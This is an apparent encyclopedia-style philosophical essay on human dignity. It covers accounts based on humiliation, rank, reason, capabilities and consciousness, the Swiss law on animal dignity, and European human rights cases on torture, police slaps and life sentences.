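If violating dignity means humiliating someone, a robber who shoots Charlie in a panic may violate his right to life but not his dignity. Etinson could accept this, since he calls even the plain version of the case a grave crime, and an act can be gravely wrong without violating dignity. But it still sounds odd to say that killing someone for a backpack doesn't violate his dignity.

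Etinson has a possible reply, because he counts moral disregard as a form of contempt, and this includes believing that someone has no moral value, or less than other people have. A robber who is prepared to kill for a backpack doesn't seem to value Charlie's life very highly. But the ordinary bicycle thief doesn't seem to value Sheila's rights very highly either. If ignoring someone's rights is enough to show contempt, the ordinary theft violates her dignity after all, and Etinson loses the contrast he started with. If it isn't enough, some cold-blooded murders don't violate the victim's dignity, such as when a man poisons his rich aunt in her sleep for the inheritance, though he is fond of her and gives her a splendid funeral.

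Etinson could say that the thief has no particular attitude towards Sheila, since he doesn't know or care whose bicycle it is. Etinson makes a similar point about a driver who cuts in front of someone at rush hour because he wants to get home. That may preserve the contrast in the case of the bicycle, but not in the case of the nephew, who knows whom he is killing. Kant would say that by exchanging his aunt's life for money, the nephew treated her as if she had a price. That seems to be an offence against her dignity even if he never looked down on her.

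Luban's position is more modest and easier to defend. He calls humiliation the paradigm of violating human dignity, but he accepts that some violations have nothing directly to do with it. The nephew's crime may be one of them, and so may Ruth's, if she kills a stranger without contempt to save five hostages. But accepting this means giving up Etinson's hope that violations of dignity are all wrongs of one special kind.

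### Does dignity depend on local custom?

What counts as respectable or insulting differs between cultures. In some, a guest who burps after dinner is complimenting the cook. The word "humiliation" is also hard to translate. Lagasca-Hiloma observes that the Filipino translation, *paghiyâ*, comes from a root that also covers shame and embarrassment, and argues that *yurak* is closer to Margalit's concept. The related phrase *pagkayurak ng pagkatao* means the desecration of a person's dignity.

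Much of this variation is harmless. Everyone can have the same duty not to insult people, even though different gestures are insulting in different places. The difficulty comes when customs are unjust, as in the many societies that look down on people for being poor, ill or out of work. Etinson thinks we ought to challenge any norm that stigmatises people for things they can't control, but that a theory of dignity must also take account of the stigma while it lasts. Nobody should think less of Sheila for needing help, but some people will, and this is part of what makes the attack on her so bad.

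If unjust customs count in Sheila's case, they may seem to count in every case. Etinson imagines a misogynistic society where men find it degrading to cook, clean or look after children. A man there may feel deeply humiliated when his wife asks him to do the washing-up, and his friends may all agree, correctly by local standards, that the request is humiliating.

Etinson replies that housework threatens only the man's standing *as a man*. The man belongs to the privileged group, so at worst he becomes women's equal, not their inferior. But the same customs do violate women's dignity, by limiting them to certain kinds of work and treating that work as inferior. Respect for human dignity therefore requires people to change the customs rather than excuse men from housework.

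This is convincing, but it relies much more on equality than on humiliation. Local custom determines what people see as lowering someone, but we need the idea of equal standing to judge whether this puts him below the place he is entitled to. A man who believed that women were naturally inferior would not learn otherwise by studying what people find humiliating. Etinson can use equal standing to sort real violations of dignity from the rest, but he needs another argument to show that everyone has equal standing.

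An unjust custom can still matter when the victim is a man. Luban describes photographs from Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, of prisoners shackled to furniture in painful positions with women's underpants over their faces. Part of the insult depends on the idea that it is shameful for a man to resemble a woman. That idea is as wrong here as in the case of the husband whose wife asked him to help with the dishes. But she was only asking for help, while the guards were using the idea to express contempt for people in their power.

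### What do people call a violation of dignity?

Etinson relies on what he thinks most people would say about his cases, and researchers have only recently begun to test how people use the word "dignity". Psychologists asked 71 people living in Britain to rate 44 short descriptions of insulting behaviour, such as a boss yelling at a dyslexic employee for reading too slowly, on a scale from 1 ("much more about respect") to 6 ("much more about dignity"). Participants rated each insult three times, once with no mention of the victim's feelings, once with the victim feeling humiliated or ashamed, and once with the victim feeling angry.

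The average rating was 3.45 when the description left out the victim's feelings, 3.67 when it said the victim felt humiliated and 3.39 when it said the victim felt angry. Mentioning humiliation therefore moved ratings towards "dignity" by only about a fifth of a point. Insults scored about half a point higher when the victim had a disability or a similar vulnerability. Ridicule made no clear difference.

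These results suggest a special connection between humiliation and dignity, as Etinson would expect, but they don't test his main argument. All 44 descriptions were of insults, so participants never compared an insult with an ordinary theft or murder. They also had to choose between dignity and respect, though a follow-up that let them rate the two separately found a similar pattern. The effect of the victim's feelings doesn't clearly support Statman, because people could have treated those feelings as a sign of how bad the insult was.

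*Distinguishing dignity*, a later preprint, reports an experiment with 277 participants on which insults people connect with dignity. The researchers told them that the victim couldn't change the insulted trait, could improve it, or didn't have it. People connected an insult more strongly with dignity when the victim plausibly had the trait and couldn't change it, and also when they thought their society stigmatised the trait. These results fit Etinson's claim that stigma matters, but they also suggest that people notice more than contempt, since a bully can be just as contemptuous about a trait his victim doesn't have.

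A much larger project, IDinsight's *Qualitative experiences of dignity in the United States*, collected stories from 4,374 people in six surveys between 2020 and 2022. But it asked them about times they felt others had treated them with respect or disrespect, so it can't show whether they would use "dignity" for something narrower.

Better surveys would help Etinson only up to a point. He and Killmister both count it in favour of a theory that it fits the way people ordinarily talk about dignity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how far a theory should have to do so. If nearly everyone said that the panicked robber had not violated Charlie's dignity, newspapers would have a good reason not to say that he had, because readers would think he had degraded Charlie as well as shot him. But a Kantian could still say that Charlie had a worth beyond any price and that the robber ignored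 it. To answer her, Etinson would need an argument about what Charlie's worth requires, which a survey of how people use the word "dignity" can't provide.

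## What gives a creature dignity, and which creatures have it?

Neither the Kantian nor Etinson has explained why Charlie had a worth or standing that his backpack lacked. We need to identify a feature that everyone with dignity has and that matters enough to explain why others must respect them.

Four creatures will help test the proposals. Mia is three months old. Daniel is forty and has a severe cognitive disability. He can't speak or follow a rule, but he knows his sister's voice and laughs when she sings. Rex is a healthy dog. Zora comes from another planet, where people argue about politics and keep their promises.

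| Proposed ground | Mia | Daniel | Rex | Zora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agency | No | No | No | Yes |
| Potential for rational agency | Yes | No, unless his genes are enough | No | Yes |
| Membership of the human species | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Creation in God's image | Yes | Yes | No, on most views | Unclear |
| Any one of several basic capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consciousness, if it is enough by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if she is conscious |
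| Being a particular individual in relations of care | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |

### Reason, and the potential for it

The Stoics, a school of Greek and Roman philosophers, held that all human beings have boundless worth because they can make moral choices. They thought this was equally true of slaves and kings, and of women and men, as Nussbaum (2008) explains in *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*. Kant likewise traced dignity to autonomy, in human beings and in any other rational being, so Zora has dignity on his view.

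Mia and Daniel can't make moral choices. Nussbaum complains that the Stoics gave no argument for denying worth to the capacities we share with other animals, such as feeling, love and everyday practical reasoning. If a carer slaps Daniel for spilling his soup, she clearly wrongs Daniel himself, not just his sister, even though he can't reason about right and wrong.

A Kantian may reply that Mia has dignity because she will probably learn to reason. But a medical student can't write prescriptions just because she will probably become a doctor, and it isn't obvious why a potential reasoner should already have the status of an actual one. Mia's potential does give her parents a reason to talk to her. The argument from potential also doesn't apply to Daniel, who will never reason in the way Kant had in mind.

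*Dignity Beyond the Human* (Perry, 2023) describes a version by the philosopher S. Matthew Liao that may include Daniel. Liao thinks human beings have dignity because they have the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the physical codes that generate it. Something may have stopped Daniel's moral agency from developing even though he has the genes for it. Liao thinks this is true of most people with genetic defects, so his account excludes very few human beings. It could also include Zora, because a different set of codes might generate moral agency in her species.

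Perry objects that whatever grounds dignity must be valuable in itself, and that these genes are not. We presumably care about them because they usually lead to moral agency, but in Daniel's case they never will. Human embryos also have these genes, so anyone who accepts Liao's account seems committed to saying that embryos have dignity too. Some people will welcome that conclusion, but a set of genetic codes is a weak basis for it.

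### Being human and being loved

Perry objects to the simpler view that Mia and Daniel have dignity because they are human, since it assumes without justification that a biological category matters morally. If a government considered only blue-eyed people in its decisions, we would demand a reason beyond their eye color. The simpler view also excludes Zora, who could ask us to justify the exclusion.

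Species may still help determine what people owe Daniel, even if it doesn't explain why he has dignity. Nussbaum thinks it is misleading to compare a child with a severe cognitive disability to a chimpanzee, because the child can't go and live happily among chimpanzees. The child will spend her life among human beings, so they should make every effort to teach her language. A chimpanzee may be able to learn some language, but has little use for it among other chimpanzees.

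Many religious people believe that human beings have dignity because God created them in his image. On this view, Mia and Daniel both have dignity, and no government can take it away. But believers disagree about what it means to be made in God's image. If it means having reason, Daniel seems not to be made in God's image. If it means having a special relationship with God that every human being has, Daniel is included, but we may want to know why God has this relationship with Daniel and not with Rex.

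The proposal also depends on God's existence. Sangiovanni, who rejects dignity as the basis of moral equality, calls the Christian premises that are hardest to prove "sectarian". A reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books objects that Sangiovanni never seriously considers the doctrine's historical importance. That may be fair, but this importance need not give an atheist any reason to accept the doctrine. Nussbaum argues that a state whose citizens have different faiths should not base its principles on any one of them. Her argument is only about what a state may appeal to, so believers may still be right about what grounds dignity.

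Other philosophers look to human relationships to explain dignity. Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, emphasises that every person is some mother's child. Robin Dillon thinks that respect should include caring about each person as the particular individual she is, not just as an example of rational nature. This fits how Daniel's sister sees him, since her love for him isn't based on his meeting a standard.

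But some people have nobody who loves them, and their claims on the rest of us are no weaker for it. Kittay can answer that nobody survives infancy unless someone looks after them, so even a friendless old man was once some mother's child. That is true of human beings, but if Zora's people hatch from eggs and never meet their parents, it would be strange to conclude that we may do as we like with them. Dillon's idea avoids this problem, because Zora can be a particular individual whether or not anyone has cared for her. But a particular chair is also an individual, so the difference must have something to do with Zora experiencing her own life.

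### Capabilities and consciousness

Nussbaum tries to include people like Daniel while keeping the idea that dignity depends on what a creature can do. What she calls basic capabilities are untrained capacities for the main activities of a life. She used to refer to them as a set, but came to think that no single capability should be essential, since requiring even a capacity for care would exclude some people. She now holds that any child of human parents who has *any* of them has full and equal human dignity. Daniel qualifies because he can love his sister. Nussbaum excludes people in a persistent vegetative state and anencephalic infants, who lack most of the brain, because she sees no striving in them.

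A dog has capacities of its own and suffers if its owner keeps it in a crate, so Nussbaum thinks it has dignity for the same reason human beings do. But she thinks each form of life has its own kind of dignity.

Nussbaum needs a way to decide which capabilities belong on her list. People also have a capacity for cruelty, and nobody owes them help in developing it. She leaves it out because nobody needs it for a life worthy of human dignity. But if we use the idea of dignity to choose the capabilities, they can't fully explain what dignity is. She accepts that she adjusts each in light of the other. That is a reasonable way to improve a theory, though it won't persuade someone who doubts that Daniel's capacity for love gives him dignity.

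Kriegel (2017), in *Dignity and the Phenomenology of Recognition-Respect*, proposes that only conscious beings can have dignity. He begins with the philosopher Galen Strawson's imaginary weather-watchers. They look like poles and can't move or make decisions, but they feel the temperature, hope for warm weather every morning, and are disappointed when it's cold. It would be wrong to pull them up and use them as beach volleyball poles, even though they don't set themselves any goals.

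Kriegel then imagines automata that behave as sensibly as we do and pursue goals of their own, but have no experiences. He thinks we would have no reason to avoid using them merely as means, and that failing to put them to work against poverty would be a serious moral mistake. If Zora is one of these automata, she has no dignity, however well she keeps her promises. A Kantian could disagree, since Zora can ask for our reasons and find fault with them. But if nothing we do to her can matter to her, it is hard to see how we could wrong her.

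To explain why consciousness matters, Kriegel describes a hotel guest ordering eggs. At first she sees the waiter as just another thing in her morning, like the pillow or the coffee mug. Then she realizes that he has experiences too, and that she is only one of the things in his morning. She can't have his experiences, however closely she studies him. Kriegel suggests that this privacy gives rise to a moral norm against overruling people about their own minds, for example by telling an annoyed husband that he isn't really upset about the dishes. Respecting this privacy is part of treating people as inviolable.

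Kriegel admits that the suggestion is speculative, and one of his own examples counts against it. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins joined at the head. Tatiana can reportedly feel it when someone tickles Krista, and each can see through the other's eyes. Krista has less privacy than other people, but surely no less dignity. The weather-watchers suggest a better explanation, which is that things matter to them. Unlike a volleyball pole, for which nothing is bad, a weather-watcher is worse off on a cold morning.

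Kriegel claims only that consciousness is necessary for dignity, though he hopes to show that it is also sufficient. If it is, Mia, Daniel and Rex all have dignity.

### Why would it be equal?

People who can reason differ in how well they do it, and also in kindness, imagination and self-control. Maffettone (2018), in *Editor's Introduction*, illustrates such differences by contrasting Mother Teresa with Donald Trump. If people have dignity because of a capacity that comes in degrees, it seems that those with more of that capacity should have more dignity.

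The political philosopher John Rawls answered this with the idea of a range property. Points inside a circle are all equally inside it, even though some are nearer the edge than others. Rawls thought moral personality works the same way. Anyone who has at least a certain minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good is a moral person, and nobody above the minimum is more of one than anybody else.

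This shows that people can be equal in one respect because of something they have unequally. But it doesn't show that we should care about being inside the circle rather than about the distance from its centre. If the capacity for justice is so important that having some of it gives people dignity, we need to know why having more of it makes no difference.

Ian Carter argues that respect requires us to treat people as opaque once they meet a minimum level of capacity, without assessing how far above it they are. He calls this opacity respect. An election official may check that a voter is old enough, but it would be insulting to test her political judgement and weight her vote accordingly. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (Carter 2021), he adds that nobody has to deny that people differ. He thinks communities construct people's moral and political status, and that they ought to base it on the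 range property, which everyone above the minimum has equally, and not on people's differing capacities.

In *Inclusive Dignity*, the political philosopher Pablo Gilabert objects that a school or hospital can't help people without looking closely at what they can and can't do. Carter could reply that a teacher may find out how well a child reads without using the result to decide how much the child matters. The bigger difficulty is that before we can stop examining someone's capacities, we have to find out whether he reaches the minimum for a sense of justice, and Daniel doesn't reach it. Rawls left the question of people below the minimum to a later stage of his theory, although he did not say that they have no rights.

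We could lower the minimum to something Daniel has, such as the ability to feel pleasure and pain. He would then have dignity, but so would Rex.

### Starting from cruelty

Sangiovanni thinks it is a mistake to look for what gives a creature dignity. In a 2017 book he criticises three traditions, which Galeotti (2018) lists as the aristocratic view (from Aristotle through Cicero to the Renaissance writer Castiglione), the Christian view, and the Kantian view. He thinks the aristocratic appeal to rank explains poorly why torture is wrong, and that the Christian premises are sectarian. He objects to accounts such as Kant's because people don't have the relevant capacities equally, and some don't have them at all. A review in a social work journal, *Humanity without dignity* (2019), says that such capacities therefore fail an "equal treatment test".

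According to Taraborrelli (2018), Sangiovanni wants "a more direct, less transcendent explanation" of why it is wrong to treat people as inferiors. He starts with the wrongs, rather than first proving that people are equal and then condemning whatever conflicts with this. People treat others as inferiors by stigmatising or dehumanising them, by treating them as children, or by using them as instruments or objects. Treating someone in these ways isn't always wrong. Someone who glances at a stranger's watch is using him as a clock, but isn't denying that they are moral equals. Sangiovanni thinks such treatment is wrong when it is socially cruel, meaning that it attacks a person's ability to maintain a sense of self and to decide how to present that self to others.

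This fits Larry Hope's case very well, since the guards left him almost no control over how anyone saw him. We can be sure their treatment of him was cruel without a theory of what makes him equal to the guards.

Sangiovanni does not think cruelty explains everything people owe one another. He distinguishes equal moral status from basic moral status, which belongs to any being with a conscious point of view from which things are good or bad. We owe such a being a justification that treats its good as mattering for its own sake, and empathy helps us recognise this. Rex presumably has this status. But basic status alone doesn't tell us what we may do to someone, or even rule out enslaving him. Maffettone finds this odd, since a person who has really taken up another's point of view should already have a good argument against owning him.

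Galeotti agrees that it is better to start from the wrongs. But according to Maffettone, she points out that a sense of self raises the same problems as reason, because some people have a stronger interest in it than others and some can have hardly any. She responds by treating it as a range property, which brings back the question of where the range should end. Parading Daniel naked through a town would be as wrong as doing it to anyone else, even if he has very little self-image to attack.

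Ariel Zylberman, another critic whom Maffettone summarises, proposes the Stoic philosopher Epictetus as an example of inequality without cruelty. Epictetus was a slave whose master, Epaphroditos, let him develop his talent for philosophy. Being a philosopher was central to how Epictetus saw himself, so his master seems to have left his sense of self intact. Sangiovanni could answer that an owner always threatens his slave's sense of self, because he can sell him at any time. But then the owner's power seems to be wrong whether or not he is cruel. Taraborrelli similarly argues that Sangiovanni gives too little weight to freedom.

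*Two concerns about the rejection of social cruelty*, a 2020 article, also suggests that Sangiovanni's theory may miss some wrongs. The nephew who poisons his aunt in her sleep might be an example. She never finds out, and he has nothing against how she sees or presents herself. Sangiovanni explains well what the guards did to Hope, but the aunt was her nephew's equal too, and her equality needs some other basis.

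### Who gets out of the fire?

The political philosopher Will Kymlicka thinks appeals to dignity are bad for animals and many human beings. In Gilabert's summary of his argument, some defenders of human rights base those rights on dignity, and base dignity on our superiority to animals. This makes it easier to ignore what happens on factory farms. It also leads people to emphasise language and moral autonomy, which leaves the rights of infants and people with cognitive disabilities "hanging by a thread". Kymlicka would prefer to base human rights on people's basic interests and their vulnerability to harm.

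He also cites psychological research showing that people who disregard animals are more likely to disregard vulnerable groups of human beings, and that the two attitudes reinforce each other. This is a good reason to be careful about how we promote human rights, but it doesn't show that human beings are not superior to animals, since a true belief can have bad effects. The point about language and autonomy is stronger, because it means that some of the people whose rights the supposed superiority should protect don't have it.

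Gilabert agrees that we should give up human supremacy, but thinks we can keep the concept of dignity. Suppose we believe that solitary confinement wrongs prisoners because human beings are social creatures, and then notice that many animals in zoos and pens are social too. Gilabert concludes that isolating the animals wrongs them as well. Someone determined to reserve dignity for human beings will instead conclude that sociability can't have been the reason. Gilabert compares his argument with the Marquis de Condorcet's, during the French Revolution, that women should take part in politics because they can reason about public matters just as men can.

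We may sometimes revise a principle if it has an implication we can't believe, but not just because it applies to someone we had hoped to leave out. Gilabert therefore accepts a broad list of grounds for dignity, including sentience, empathy, creativity and reasoning, and holds that any one of them is enough.

He also thinks that if we can save only a human being or a dog from a wildfire, we should save the human being, who has a wider range of valuable capacities. But he doesn't want to rank human beings in this way. If the fire threatened Daniel and a professor, he would find it odious to compare their capacities. He admits that these reactions may conflict, and he has not resolved the conflict. It arises because four claims all seem plausible:

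- All human beings have equal dignity.
- A dog has less dignity than a human being, or none.
- A being's own valuable capacities determine how much dignity it has.
- Some human beings have no more of these capacities than some animals do.

These claims can't all be true. A strict Kantian rejects the first, and anyone who bases dignity on species or on being made in God's image rejects the third. The fourth is a factual claim, and the most severe disabilities make it hard to deny.

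Perry gives up the second. He thinks dignity has one ground, the capacity to value, which a being has if its experiences matter to it. Dignity has no degrees, so Rex has as much as Mia. Perry thinks it gives both of them the same fundamental right, to have others consider their interest in leading a life they value. To respect this right, we have to think properly about what is at stake for each creature and act on the result.

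Perry denies that we would have to toss a coin to decide whom to save from the fire. Human beings tend to value more things than dogs do, so they usually have more to lose. Equal consideration can therefore lead us to save the human being without giving the dog a lower status. But the professor may also value more things than Daniel. If having more to lose justifies saving Mia before Rex, it seems to justify saving the professor before Daniel. This is better than saying that Daniel has less dignity, but his sister may still find it hard to accept.

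We may not learn much about dignity from the choice in the fire. A mother who saves her own daughter first doesn't believe that her neighbour's daughter has less worth. Perhaps we favour human beings for a similar reason, because we share our lives with them and depend on them. This would explain why we should treat Daniel and the professor alike. But a racist could say the same about his own race, so we would have to show why sharing a human life justifies partiality when sharing a skin colour does not. Nussbaum's remark that Daniel has no other community to live in is at least a start.

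### Can dignity be outweighed?

Animal dignity has been a constitutional principle in Switzerland since 1992, under the name "dignity of creatures", and protecting it has been a main purpose of the national animal welfare law since 2008, according to Bolliger's *Legal Protection of Animal Dignity in Switzerland* (2016). The *Animal Welfare Act of 16 December 2005* defines dignity as an animal's inherent worth, which people must respect when dealing with it.

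Besides pain, suffering and harm, the Act counts anxiety, humiliation, major interference with an animal's appearance or abilities, and excessive use of it as an instrument as strains on the animal. If an owner dyes her poodle pink for a party, the dog may not mind, but Bolliger explains that the law protects animals from humiliation even when they suffer no injury. This resembles Luban's view that party guests could humiliate an unconscious student. But the guests lowered the student below the place she was entitled to among other people, and it is less clear what place the poodle has lost.

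People may still impose strains on animals for a good enough reason. The Federal Food Safety and Veterinary Office's *Dignity of the animal* explains that the authorities weigh the interests on each side. If weightier interests justify a strain, it does not disregard the animal's dignity. A researcher may therefore get permission to hurt mice if the experiment is important enough.

Human dignity doesn't usually work this way. Even philosophers who accept thresholds have in mind stakes like the destruction of a city, not the benefits of a useful experiment. Ruth would also still owe the woman's family an apology. Under the Swiss Act, however, a justified strain does not disregard the mouse's dignity, so there is nothing to apologise for.

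An experiment on Daniel might distress him no more than it would distress a monkey, and teach doctors just as much. Swiss officials could weigh the monkey's distress against the benefit to patients, but nobody would let them do this with Daniel. Nozick described a position of this kind as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Daniel's dignity rules out the experiment, while the monkey's dignity only requires the officials to take its distress seriously. Both kinds of dignity imply that a creature matters for its own sake, but if dignity includes protection against being sacrificed for others, the monkey has something weaker that is also called dignity.

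Hehemann, in *The Protection of the Dignity of Laboratory Animals in Switzerland*, argues that animal dignity also has a core that nothing can outweigh. This core forbids extreme cruelty, denying an animal its essential natural needs, and treating it exclusively as an instrument. That would put some real limits on what people may do to animals, and bring animal dignity closer to ours. But the core must be quite small if it allows animal experiments, since a mouse bred for an experiment that will kill it seems to be treated exclusively as an instrument.

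*Slaying the Swiss unicorn of animal dignity* (2024) concludes that the law undermines the dignity it is supposed to protect and helps ensure that people can use animals merely as means. This seems right about the mouse, if having dignity means that others may not use a creature up for their own purposes. It is less fair about the poodle, because a party would not be a good enough reason for what its owner wants to do to it.

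## What must, may and must not be done to someone with dignity?

Swiss officials may weigh a mouse's dignity against the benefits of an experiment. Human dignity allows such weighing only in some cases. A police officer may shoot a man who is about to stab a child, if nothing else will stop him. Once he is in handcuffs at the police station, she may not slap him. Almost anyone would rather be slapped than shot, so the amount of harm can't explain the difference.

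People also appeal to dignity to claim help. Gilabert, in *Human Rights, Human Dignity, and Power*, writes that we ought to treat anyone who has dignity in "respectful and helpful ways". He notes that the Vienna Declaration, a 1993 statement of human rights principles, condemns both torture and extreme poverty as violations of human dignity. Ending poverty, unlike refraining from torture, requires a government to act.

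If someone has dignity, it might follow that others must not do something to her, that they may do it, or that they must do something for her. European judges have decided cases of all three kinds, and we can use their decisions to compare the four accounts of dignity: a worth without price, a rank or standing to make claims, inviolability, and protection from humiliation.

### The kidnapper who wouldn't talk

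In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, lured an eleven-year-old boy to his flat and suffocated him. He then demanded a million euros from the parents, as if their son were still alive. The police watched him collect the money and arrested him that afternoon. He told them that two other men were hiding the boy in a hut by a lake.

By the next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, feared that the boy was close to death from hunger and cold. He ordered a detective to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and, if necessary, to have a specially trained officer inflict it under medical supervision, without leaving marks. After about ten minutes of threats, Gäfgen revealed where he had put the body.

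A Frankfurt court convicted both policemen. It rejected their defence of necessity, holding that the protection of human dignity allows no exceptions and no balancing of interests. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police were trying to save a child, but held that nobody may inflict torture or inhuman or degrading treatment "even in circumstances where the life of an individual is at risk". The judges classed the threat as inhuman treatment because they did not think it cruel enough to be torture, but Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans both absolutely.

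If the police had caught Gäfgen strangling the boy, they would have been allowed to shoot him. Daschner's defenders can say that, as far as Daschner knew, Gäfgen was killing the boy just as surely by staying silent. Gäfgen could have avoided the pain at any time by saying where the boy was, which he had a duty to do anyway. On this view, hurting him would have been a way of defending the boy from someone who was still attacking him.

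Why torture can be wrong even where killing is permitted is better explained by how torture works than by how much it hurts, since most people would choose an hour of pain over death. Shooting an attacker can stop him without his cooperation, but a torturer needs his victim's cooperation and tries to get it by using the victim's own body against him. The European Court of Human Rights counts treatment as degrading if it may break a person's "physical or moral resistance" or drive him to act against his will or conscience.

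Judges also put pressure on people's wills when they jail witnesses who refuse to testify. But a witness can think it over, and some decide to stay in jail. A torturer aims to cause pain that nobody can decide to bear. Unlike a man with a knife, the torturer's victim is also powerless. Manfred Nowak, a former UN investigator of torture, has suggested that this powerlessness and the authorities' control over the victim may matter at least as much as how badly they hurt him, according to the legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2020).

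A Kantian can say that the police tried to use Gäfgen as a source of information without his consent, and so merely as a means. But Kant allowed people to use force against someone who wrongfully interferes with another's freedom, so she would have to add that this right doesn't cover every kind of force. Waldron's account rules out the threat more directly. Athenian courts tortured slaves for their evidence, but on his account everyone now has a high rank, so nobody may be treated that way.

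Torture also humiliates its victims, but if that is the main objection, we need to know why sparing a murderer humiliation should matter more than saving a child.

Kamm's inviolability constraint protects people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, like the woman whose body the hostage-taker wanted. It would forbid the police to torture Gäfgen's innocent mother to make him talk, but it doesn't clearly forbid them to torture Gäfgen himself.

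### A slap in a police station

In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that police in Brussels had slapped two brothers who lived next to the police station. Saïd Bouyid, who was seventeen, had forgotten his keys and was ringing the doorbell of his family's home one afternoon in 2003 when a plain-clothes officer asked to see his identity card. He refused, and the officer took him to the station. Saïd said that the officer slapped him there when he protested. Two months later another officer questioned his brother Mohamed, told him not to lean on the desk and, according to Mohamed, slapped him too. Both officers denied it, but each brother had seen a doctor on the day he said he was slapped.

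A panel of seven judges had decided unanimously that this did not violate Article 3, but the court's Grand Chamber overruled them by fourteen votes to three. The majority held that police officers diminish a person's dignity whenever they use force that the person's conduct has not made strictly necessary, and that this violates Article 3 "whatever the impact on the person in question". They added that people express their individuality and deal with others through their faces, and that a slap from an officer underlines the officer's superiority over someone in his control.

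The three dissenters agreed that the slaps were unacceptable and diminished the brothers' dignity. But they thought treatment had to reach a certain severity to count as degrading, and that these isolated slaps by exasperated men, with no lasting effects, did not reach it. They worried that the judgment would trivialise Article 3, and asked whether a state could still deport someone to a country where he risked being slapped once. They also complained that the majority had discussed dignity at length without explaining how to understand it.

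The last complaint is fair, but the dissenters' main argument seems to assume that only very grave wrongs can be absolutely forbidden. An article from the University of Birmingham suggests that the disagreement arose from a similar idea, that ill-treatment of this kind must be exceptional. A ban can be absolute because there is never a good enough reason to do what it forbids. This may be true of a small wrong because it achieves so little; for example, no officer needs to slap a man for leaning on a desk. If Mohamed had taken an overdose and the officer had slapped him to keep him awake, the blow might have hurt just as much, but it would not have been an insult.

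A state may be absolutely forbidden to slap people without having an absolute duty to protect them from every slap by someone else. It would therefore be reasonable for a state to consider how serious a danger a person would face if deported before deciding whether it has to let them stay.

The accounts based on rank and humiliation best explain what was wrong with the slaps. People have often slapped those they considered their inferiors, and the brothers could hardly slap the officers back. A Kantian can condemn the officers' contempt even if the officers weren't using the brothers for anything. Inviolability explains little here, since nobody was sacrificing the brothers for the greater good. Burri thinks Ruth may step on a stranger's toes to save five people, and would presumably also let her slap the stranger to save them.

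### What may we do to wrongdoers?

All four accounts allow the officer to shoot the man with the knife. She doesn't use him, since she would rather he weren't there. Respecting someone's high rank never meant letting him stab you, and the man has made himself liable to defensive force. If she shoots only because she has to, she need not feel or show any contempt for him.

The German judges who struck down the aviation law pointed to attackers' responsibility for their own choices. That responsibility can't fully explain why defensive killing is permissible, because most people think the officer may also shoot a man who is attacking the child in a psychotic delusion. In that case, it seems to matter more that the child has a claim not to be killed and that the man has no claim to be allowed to kill the child.

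He keeps his other claims, though. The officer must stop shooting once he drops the knife, and call an ambulance if he is still alive. She may not make him beg, and she may not pose for photographs with his body. Dignity permits the shooting but restricts how she carries it out. Dignity rules out torture however it is carried out, so it made no difference that Daschner had arranged for a doctor to be there.

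Prison needs a different justification, because the attack is over by the time a judge sends anyone there. The philosopher Herbert Morris argued in his 1968 paper "Persons and Punishment" that people have a *right* to punishment. According to *The Right to Punishment*, a set of Pomona College course notes, he compared a system that controls behaviour by punishing people for choosing to break the rules with one that gives them therapy. Morris thought we have a right to be treated as persons, which involves having others respect our choices, and that only the punishment system respects them.

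Suppose a woman forges cheques. A judge may tell her that she knew the law, chose to break it, and must spend two years in prison. In a therapy system, doctors would regard the forgery as a symptom and keep her until they had cured her. The clinic might be more comfortable than the prison, but nobody there would treat the forgery as something she chose to do.

The forger could sensibly object if the state proposed to drug her into honesty, and she might well prefer prison, so a right to punishment is less odd than it sounds, even though hardly anyone wants to exercise it. A more serious problem is that Morris compares only two systems. According to another set of Pomona College notes, he thinks every society needs some system for regulating behaviour. Even so, punishment could respect people more than compulsory therapy does and still not respect them enough. Alabama was punishing Larry Hope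 for something he had chosen to do, but its use of the hitching post was still disrespectful. The argument also doesn't apply to people like Daniel, who can't follow rules.

Respect for people's choices also limits the reasons for punishing them. *Punishment and Crime* sets out the philosopher Antony Duff's objection that punishing criminals to deter crime sacrifices them for the good of others. If a judge gave a forger seven years instead of two to frighten other forgers, a Kantian could say that he was using her merely as a means for the extra five years.

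### Prison without hope

Three English prisoners complained about sentences that required them to stay in prison for the rest of their lives. Under the government's published policy, a minister would release such prisoners only if they were terminally ill or physically incapacitated and further conditions were met. In *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights decided by sixteen votes to one that imprisoning them on these terms violated the ban on inhuman and degrading punishment.

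The judges accepted that a state may give a murderer a life sentence and keep him in prison until he dies if he remains dangerous. But they said the state must at some point review whether he has changed so much that there is no longer a good reason to hold him. They noted wide international support for carrying out this review within twenty-five years. They did not count letting a man go home to die as a real prospect of release.

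The judges reasoned that the balance between punishment, deterrence, public protection and rehabilitation can shift over the years, so a sentence that was just at the start may not stay just. They added that without a review, a prisoner may never be able to atone, whatever he does, and that the longer he lives, the longer his punishment lasts. They also cited the German Federal Constitutional Court, which had held that human dignity requires the state to give every prisoner some chance of regaining his freedom. In a separate opinion, Judge Ann Power-Forde wrote that even people who have done terrible things keep the capacity to change, and that the judgment protected "the right to hope".

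The British government had argued that some crimes deserve lifelong imprisonment, and that a crime does not become less grave as time passes. This is hard to answer if punishment is only about the crime, but Morris's argument suggests a reply. If the state punishes a man out of respect for his choices, it seems arbitrary to respect the choice he made one night in his twenties and ignore everything he has chosen in the thirty years since. Adams also starts from Morris's argument in *Retribution Requires Rehabilitation*, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

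But the government could say that it respects the prisoner's later choices by admiring him for them, and that admiration is no reason to let him out. A Kantian might agree, since Kant thought that murderers should be executed. The judgment fits better with the idea that dignity is a standing to make claims. A prisoner with this standing can ask why he is still in prison, and someone has to give him an answer that takes account of who he is now.

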